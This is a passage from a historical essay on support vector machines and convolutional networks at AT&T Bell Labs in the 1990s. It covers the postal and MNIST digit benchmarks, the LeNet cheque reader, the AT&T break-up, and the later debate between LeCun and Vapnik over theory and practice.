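At the solution, w is a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. The number αᵢ is zero for every example except those nearest the boundary, which are called support vectors. Deleting any other example and retraining would give the same boundary.

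The method is sensitive to bad data, because a single mislabelled digit can move the boundary a long way. Boser and colleagues used this sensitivity to find bad examples. The examples with the largest αᵢ were often meaningless or ambiguous images, so a person could check those first and remove the bad ones. This reduced the errors of flat boundaries on the postal digits.

### Working in 33,000 dimensions

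A flat boundary on raw pixels is too crude for handwriting because it adds up the evidence from each pixel separately. The product of two pixels is more informative, since it is large only when both are dark. An image of 256 pixels has 32,640 products of two different pixels and 256 squares, which together with the original pixels make 33,152 features.

The kernel makes it unnecessary to compute the features in the larger space. To classify a new image x, the machine computes Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b, and training also uses the examples only through their dot products. Any function that gives the dot product in the larger space can replace these dot products. For polynomials of degree 2, the function is K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)².

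With only two pixels, it is short enough to multiply out:

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + 1)² = u₁²v₁² + u₂²v₂² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + 2u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ + 1

The right-hand side is the dot product of two longer lists, (u₁², u₂², √2u₁u₂, √2u₁, √2u₂, 1) and the same list made from v. For 256 pixels, the computer multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds up the results, adds 1 and squares the total. That takes 257 multiplications and gives the exact dot product over all 33,152 features, plus the constant 1. For degree 7, it raises the total to the seventh power instead of squaring it.

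Flat boundaries in this space have a VC dimension of about 33,000, several times the number of training digits, which makes the bound above worthless. Vapnik solves this problem by requiring a wide margin. If all the points lie in a sphere of radius R, boundaries with a margin of at least M have a VC dimension of at most R²/M² + 1, however many dimensions the space has. Maximizing the margin therefore also minimizes this limit on capacity.

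This argument has a gap, because the theorem applies to a margin chosen in advance, while the machine finds its margin from the training data. The theorem makes it plausible that wide margins help, but it doesn't by itself guarantee the result of a particular training run.

### Allowing for errors

The 1992 method required a boundary with every training example on the correct side, so someone had to remove any examples that made this impossible. Cortes and Vapnik gave each example a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0 and relaxed the requirement to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. An example with ξᵢ between 0 and 1 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and one with ξᵢ above 1 is on the wrong side.

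The machine then minimizes ½w·w plus a penalty for slack. The simplest penalty is C Σξᵢ, although Cortes and Vapnik squared the sum in their experiments. A larger C puts more weight on avoiding errors and less on a wide margin, so C sets the trade-off between training error and capacity. They would have preferred minimizing the number of errors, but no fast method is known for doing that. Adding up the sizes of the violations instead keeps the function bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

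### Results on the postal digits

Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, each to separate one digit from the other nine, on about 7,300 postal digits and tested them on 2,000 more. They labeled each test image as the digit whose classifier gave the highest output.

| Degree of polynomial | Test error (%) | Support vectors per classifier | Dimensions, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 200 | 256 |
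| 2 | 4.7 | 127 | about 33,000 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 148 | about 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4.3 | 165 | about 10⁹ |
| 5 | 4.3 | 175 | about 10¹² |
| 6 | 4.2 | 185 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 7 | 4.3 | 190 | about 10¹⁶ |

Using products of pixels cut the errors by more than half. Beyond degree 3, the error rate hardly changed, with differences of at most four digits. The largest dimension counts in the table seem to include the same product several times in different orders. Without the repeats, degree 7 has about 1.6 × 10¹³ dimensions, which is still billions for every training example. By the usual reasoning about adjustable weights, such a machine should have failed badly on new digits, but it did not. This is the best evidence in the paper that the number of dimensions is the wrong thing to worry about.

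The claim to have beaten LeCun's network is weaker. Cortes and Vapnik gave its error rate as 5.1 per cent and cited the 1990 paper, but that figure matches the 1989 network. The smaller 1990 network had an error rate of 4.6 per cent on handwritten digits. The degree-2 machine did no better than that, and the best support vector machine made about eight fewer errors in 2,000 digits. Cortes and Vapnik had also centred, straightened and smoothed the images to build in knowledge about handwriting, which gave the support vector machine some help.

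They used no such preparation on a larger set from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. A degree-4 machine misread 1.1 per cent of the test digits. Colleagues who ran the benchmark remarked that it would have done as well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. A convolutional network would lose its main advantage on scrambled images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

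The support vectors also gave a much better bound on the error than the VC dimension did. If you remove a training example that isn't a support vector and train again, the boundary doesn't change and the machine still classifies that example correctly. Mistakes can come only from support vectors, so the expected error is at most their expected share of the training set. For degree 7 that share was 190 in 7,300, or 2.6 per cent. Across all the degrees, this bound stayed below 3 per cent for a single classifier, and the actual test error stayed below 1.5 per cent. The number of support vectors is known only after training, when a test set can measure the error directly, but the bound needs no extra labelled examples.

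### Predicting errors on a large training set

Theory could also save computer time. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, including Vapnik and Denker, looked for a way to tell which classifiers were worth training on a full database, since one run could take three weeks. They warned that if every candidate was trained on a small sample, the one that did best at 10,000 examples might be the wrong choice for any database larger than 15,000.

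Their method uses the training error as well as the test error. As the number of examples l grows, the test error usually falls, and the training error rises because a larger set is harder to fit. They assumed that both approach the same final value, a, at the same rate:

test error = a + b/lᵅ

training error = a − b/lᵅ

The test and training errors then add up to 2a, whatever the size of the training set, and the difference between them is 2b/lᵅ. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the sum and the difference both form straight lines. A researcher measures the errors on a few modest training sets, draws the lines and extends them to the full database. In an invented example, a classifier has a test error of 7 per cent and a training error of 3 per cent at 1,000 examples, so a is 5 per cent. If α is 1, the difference shrinks from 4 points to 0.4 at 10,000 examples, and the test error should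 be 5.2 per cent.

The first test used a flat boundary to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Cortes and colleagues measured errors on at most 2,560 examples and predicted the curves up to 15,360. The predictions agreed excellently with the measurements. They then compared LeCun's network with a new version that had more feature maps. From three training-set sizes, they predicted that the new network would make fewer than half as many errors at 60,000 digits. They went ahead with the full training, and the measured error was close to the prediction. The prediction was useful for a practical decision, but they checked it for only one network at one training-set size.

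The formula had some theoretical support, from physics rather than from Vapnik's bounds. Statistical mechanics calculations for simple classifiers with many weights gave the same symmetrical curves, with α between ½ and 1. These calculations describe the average case, whereas the VC bound covers the worst case. In the experiments, the errors also converged more slowly on harder tasks, which had a larger a, and none of the theories explained this.

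Not every classifier follows such a curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of later research, describes "ill-behaved" cases in which performance fails to improve with more data. Even when the formula holds, the term *a* sets a floor on error that more examples of the same kind cannot lower. Bad data can raise that floor, and Cortes and Jackel patented a way to estimate the limit that data quality imposes (*Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*).

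## How the two views were tested, and how the department ended

LeCun and Vapnik argued often in the early 1990s. *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014) gives LeCun's account. Vapnik believed in his bounds and worried that nobody could control the capacity of a neural network as clearly as that of a support vector machine (SVM). LeCun replied that neural networks have bounds too, since their VC dimension is finite, and that controlling capacity mattered less than computing a complicated function efficiently. He saw an SVM as a system with only two layers, where the first compares a new image with stored training examples and the second adds up the results. Such a machine learns no features. LeCun thought that if it worked from raw pixels, it would be hopeless, or at least very inefficient, at recognizing things that shift, turn or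 change size.

LeCun would use a method that worked even if nobody could satisfactorily explain why, while Vapnik wanted one he could justify. The disagreement mattered only if the unexplained method worked better, and the department could measure whether it did.

SVMs were also less well understood than the argument implies. Burges, who worked on SVMs himself, wrote in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (1998) that no theory yet guaranteed they would generalize well. He thought critics could fairly object wherever the bounds were loose, and wrote that in those cases "we must rely on experiment to be the judge."

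### The 1995 comparison

Eleven members and colleagues ran the main experiment, with LeCun as first author and Vapnik as last. Two sets of digits they had used earlier were no longer adequate. The first, written by twelve friends of the researchers, was too easy. The second, the postal set, had only 2,007 test digits, so an error rate of 3 per cent meant about 60 mistakes, and a few digits classified correctly by luck could change the ranking.

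NIST, the standards institute, had a much larger collection of handwritten digits, but its training digits came from paid census workers and its test digits came from uncooperative high school students. Entrants in a NIST competition who had expected error rates below 1 per cent did much worse on the students' digits. LeCun and colleagues explained that most of their methods now used Vapnik's structural risk minimization, which needs training and test examples from the same source. They therefore mixed digits from both groups to make a training set of 60,000 and a test set of 10,000. They named the result MNIST, for modified NIST, and it became a standard benchmark.

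| Method | Test error (%) | Training (days) | Seconds per digit | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Fully connected network | 1.6 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1 | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Three LeNet 4s | 0.7 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Tangent distance | 1.1 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
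| SVM | 1.1 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

The LeNets are convolutional networks of increasing size. LeNet 1 is close to the 1990 network, and LeNet 5 has about 60,000 adjustable values. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training image and gives a new digit the label of the stored images most like it. Tangent distance, which Simard and his co-workers devised, also labels a digit by finding the most similar stored images, but it ignores small shifts, tilts and changes in line thickness when comparing images.

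The best result came from a committee of three LeNet 4s. The group trained the first in the usual way, the second on equal numbers of digits that the first had got right and wrong, and the third on digits where the first two disagreed. The second and third networks ran only when the first was unsure, and LeCun and colleagues wrote that the committee needed only about 1.75 times the computation of a single network. Their reported time of 0.5 seconds per digit is therefore probably a misprint for 0.05.

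LeNet 5 made about 90 errors and the SVM about 110, a difference that could be due to chance. The committee made 70, and chance is a less likely explanation for its lead over the SVM. But LeNet 5 and the committee had also trained on distorted copies of the digits, and the SVM had not. LeNet 4, which trained only on the originals, tied with the SVM at an error rate of 1.1 per cent. The two also tied on the share of digits they had to reject to bring the error rate on the rest down to 0.5 per cent, which matters more to a customer. Both had to reject 1.8 per cent.

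Later results narrowed the gap further. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reported error rates of 0.95 per cent for LeNet 5 without distorted copies of the training images and 0.8 per cent with them. By then Schölkopf had also reached 0.8 per cent, with a modified SVM that used knowledge about images. Much of the difference in accuracy had come from how much knowledge of handwriting each side had built into its machine.

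The networks had a much larger advantage in speed and memory. The SVM took 50 times as long as LeNet 5 to read a digit, because it compared each digit with about 25,000 stored examples. It also needed about 46 times the memory, and this figure understates the gap, since LeCun and colleagues counted four bytes for each network weight when one would have been enough. The SVM trained in half the time, but LeCun and colleagues considered training time almost irrelevant to a customer.

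This advantage also shrank. By 1998 Burges had found a way to replace the stored examples with a much smaller set, which cut the work per digit from about 14 million multiplications and additions to 650,000. The error rate stayed at 1.1 per cent. The new total was only about 60 per cent more than LeNet 5 needed.

So in 1995 a bank or post office had good reason to buy a convolutional network. The evidence was less clear for a researcher choosing what to study, because the SVM was new and had matched LeNet 4 without any built-in knowledge of images.

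### Networks that were too large

The fully connected network in the table had about 123,300 weights, twice the number of training digits, and its connections were not designed for images. Both LeCun's and Vapnik's reasoning implied that it should do badly, but it misread only 1.6 per cent of the test digits. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery".

In 1998 LeCun and colleagues offered a conjecture that used Vapnik's theory to explain a neural network's success. Early in training the weights are small, and a unit with small weights responds almost in proportion to its input, so the whole network behaves like a one-layer machine with low capacity. Capacity rises as the weights grow. If training stops at a good moment, the network has in effect searched the simple rules before the complicated ones. LeCun and colleagues described this as an almost perfect, "if fortuitous",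 version of structural risk minimization, but added that the explanation needed more evidence.

The way a network was connected still affected its accuracy. The group had straightened slanted digits before giving them to the fully connected network. On digits that had not been straightened, a similar network misread 4.7 per cent, while LeNet 4 misread 1.1 per cent.

The number of weights is a poor guide to capacity. Burges retells an example that Denker found with E. Levin, a machine with one adjustable number, α, which labels x positive when sin(αx) is above zero. With α = 101π, it labels 0.1 positive and 0.01 negative. Other values of α give the other labellings of these two points. The same method works for any number of points if each is a tenth of the one before, so one weight is enough for infinite VC dimension. Burges also points out that a nearest-neighbour classifier can work well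 even though its capacity is infinite and the bound therefore gives no information about it.

Backpropagation also lacks the SVM's guarantee of finding the best solution. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that this did not seem to be a problem in practice, and that nobody knew why.

Theory was still useful to the people building networks. SVMs and tangent distance had beaten LeNet 1, so LeCun's side looked for something better. Estimates of capacity, based on learning curves of the kind Cortes had studied, indicated that a larger network would help. This search led to LeNet 4 and LeNet 5.

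### Reading cheques

To read the amount on a cheque, a program has to find it among dates and serial numbers, cut it into characters and identify each one. Cutting and identifying depend on each other, because the program can't be sure where one character ends until it knows what the character is.

LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner built a system that puts off deciding where one character ends and the next begins. It cuts the ink into small pieces and tries every way of grouping neighbouring pieces into characters. LeNet 5 gives each group a penalty for each character it might be, which is low if the group looks like that character. The system discards strings that could not be an amount of money, adds up the penalties for each remaining reading and chooses the one with the lowest total.

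Suppose someone writes $8 and the program cuts the 8 down the middle. The right half looks like a 3, and the left half might look like a 1. If the whole 8 has a penalty of 1.2, and the halves have penalties of 0.7 as a 1 and 0.3 as a 3, the program chooses $13 because its total penalty is only 1.0. Both are valid amounts, so the rules about money don't prevent the error.

Training only on complete digits would not fix this, since the network would never see half an 8. People could label thousands of fragments by hand, but they would find it slow and would struggle to be consistent. The group instead trained the whole system on images of cheques labelled only with the correct amount. If C is the total penalty of a reading, the error to reduce is

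E = C(correct reading) + ln Σ e^(−C)

where the sum runs over all the readings. In the example, E is about 0.8, which amounts to giving $8 a probability of 45 per cent. Backpropagation carries this error back through the choice of reading and into LeNet 5's weights. It lowers the penalty for the whole 8 and raises the penalties for the halves, so the network learns that half an 8 is not a 3 without anyone telling it so.

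The gain from training everything together shows most clearly in a related system for pen computers. LeCun and colleagues found that this training cut the system's error rate on whole words from 4.6 to 3.2 per cent when it used a dictionary of about 25,000 words. The test had only 881 words, so that was about a dozen fewer mistakes. Without the dictionary, the rate fell from 22.5 to 17 per cent.

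Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that, in tests on a mixture of business and personal cheques, the cheque reader read 50 per cent correctly, rejected 49 per cent and got 1 per cent wrong. That was better than the level at which banks thought automatic reading would pay. Clerks still had to read the rejected cheques, and about one in 50 of the amounts the machine accepted was wrong. Companies that assembled banking systems tested it independently and found it better than several commercial rivals. NCR, a subsidiary of AT&T, built it into its machines, and a bank began using it in June 1996.

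This was the kind of evidence LeCun favoured. The bank wanted few errors and few rejections, and no theorem covered a system that cut, read and interpreted all at once. The reported tests did not include a cheque reader built on SVMs, so they support the networks but do not show that SVMs would have failed. Still, LeCun and his colleagues thought that being able to train a neural network inside a larger system in this way was a big advantage.

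People often repeat that the system read 10 to 20 per cent of all American cheques. LeCun gave Piatetsky that range for some point in the late 1990s, but in a biographical sketch he dates it to the early 2000s. His older home page gives "an estimated 10 percent", and the journalist Cade Metz wrote "more than 10 percent", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. None of these sources includes a count of the cheques read.

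Americans wrote more than 40 billion cheques a year at the time, so 10 per cent would be at least 11 million a day. The figures from the 1990s are lower, and they conflict. Le Cun and colleagues wrote of millions of cheques a month. The 1998 paper gives several million a day in its abstract and millions a month in its introduction. Even several million a day would be only a few per cent of the total. The system may well have reached 10 per cent later, as NCR sold more machines, but LeCun seems to be the only source for that estimate.

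### The break-up of 1996

In September 1995 AT&T announced its second break-up, into a telephone company that kept the AT&T name, an equipment maker called Lucent, and a separate NCR. The split took effect in 1996, but LeCun sometimes dates it to 1995, probably because it was announced that year.

AT&T's breakup divided the cheque reader among all three companies just as the first bank was putting it to use. LeCun told Mitchell that the researchers stayed with AT&T, in a laboratory now called AT&T Labs. The engineers who had turned their networks into products went to Lucent, along with the Bell Labs name. NCR sold the machines and received the two patents on convolutional networks, although LeCun said nobody there knew what one was. He said he "was kind of depressed for a while", and he opened champagne when the patents expired in 2007.

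The SVM researchers were split between the two companies. Vapnik and Cortes went to AT&T Labs, but Burges was at Lucent's Bell Laboratories by 1998. LeCun's group did not move far at first, since the cheque paper by LeCun, Bottou and Bengio lists their address as AT&T Labs in Holmdel. By 1998 the group was in Red Bank, a few miles away.

LeCun succeeded Jackel as head of the group. He told Mitchell that this was because interests had shifted, apparently meaning Jackel's, but didn't say what Jackel did next. The department became the Image Processing Research Department, and on his home page LeCun calls Jackel's department its "ancestor". In 1997 LeCun also became general chair of the Snowbird workshop, which Jackel had mostly run.

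With no product group to work with, LeCun decided to stop researching neural networks. He spent about five years on DjVu, a method for compressing scanned pages so that people could send them over the early internet. It made colour scans five to ten times smaller than the usual formats did. Cortes moved to data mining, the search for useful patterns in very large databases.

The rivals kept working together for a while. LeCun, Bengio, Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik wrote a joint abstract at AT&T Labs, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, which treats neural networks and SVMs as two methods of the same kind. It proposes applying such methods to fault prediction and marketing, which are closer to a telephone company's needs than reading cheques.

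### Out of favour and back

LeCun recalled that by the time the long paper on the cheque reader came out in 1998, machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks and even mocked them. He blamed a preference for methods with easier theory. The digit results partly support him, since they gave researchers no reason to give up on networks.

But researchers also had practical reasons to like SVMs. Burges listed applications such as finding faces in photographs, sorting texts and predicting time series, and reported that in most of them SVMs matched or clearly beat competing methods. Neural networks did poorly when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, according to Understanding AI. Computers were too slow, and collections of labelled images were too small.

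Both had changed by 2012. In ImageNet, a yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on more than a million examples. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, AlexNet. Its five best guesses included the right category for 85 per cent of the pictures, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable values, compared with 60,000 in LeNet 5. In 1995 LeCun, Vapnik and their co-authors had predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as training databases grew, although they were thinking mainly of speed and memory rather than accuracy, which was where AlexNet won.

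Computer vision researchers had been slow to accept neural networks before AlexNet's win. LeCun told Mitchell about a paper he submitted to a computer vision conference shortly before then. His network matched or beat the best results at labelling every pixel in a photograph, and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviewers rejected the paper, and one asked why anyone would learn features that they could design by hand. By 2014, he said with some exaggeration, the same conference would not accept a paper without neural networks.

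Vapnik remained unconvinced after AlexNet. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* reported a 2015 discussion in which he acknowledged that deep learning, the newer name for training networks with many layers, performed impressively on practical problems, but still thought it had the flavour of brute force. He suggested that ideas come from either God or the devil, and that the difference is that God is clever.

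LeCun has been just as consistent. In late 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because so much of it lacked theory. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He wrote that attitudes like Rahimi's had made researchers abandon neural networks for over ten years. In March 2026 he told Mitchell that it was "completely wrong methodologically" to dismiss a better-performing method because your theory doesn't apply to it.

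AlexNet is strong evidence that researchers gave up too much, but weaker evidence that they should have known better in 1998, when nobody had the computers or the photographs to train such a network. LeCun himself stopped working on neural networks for about six years, in large part because of the break-up, and he told Mitchell that no one was to blame.

Cortes told the ACM in 2023 that SVMs have a very solid theory with guarantees of generalization, and that deep learning has "no clear generalization guarantee yet". She was still impressed by large language models. Asked whether machine learning would soon get a solid mathematical foundation, she said that she hoped so, but that it was unclear how much progress anyone could make with deep learning.
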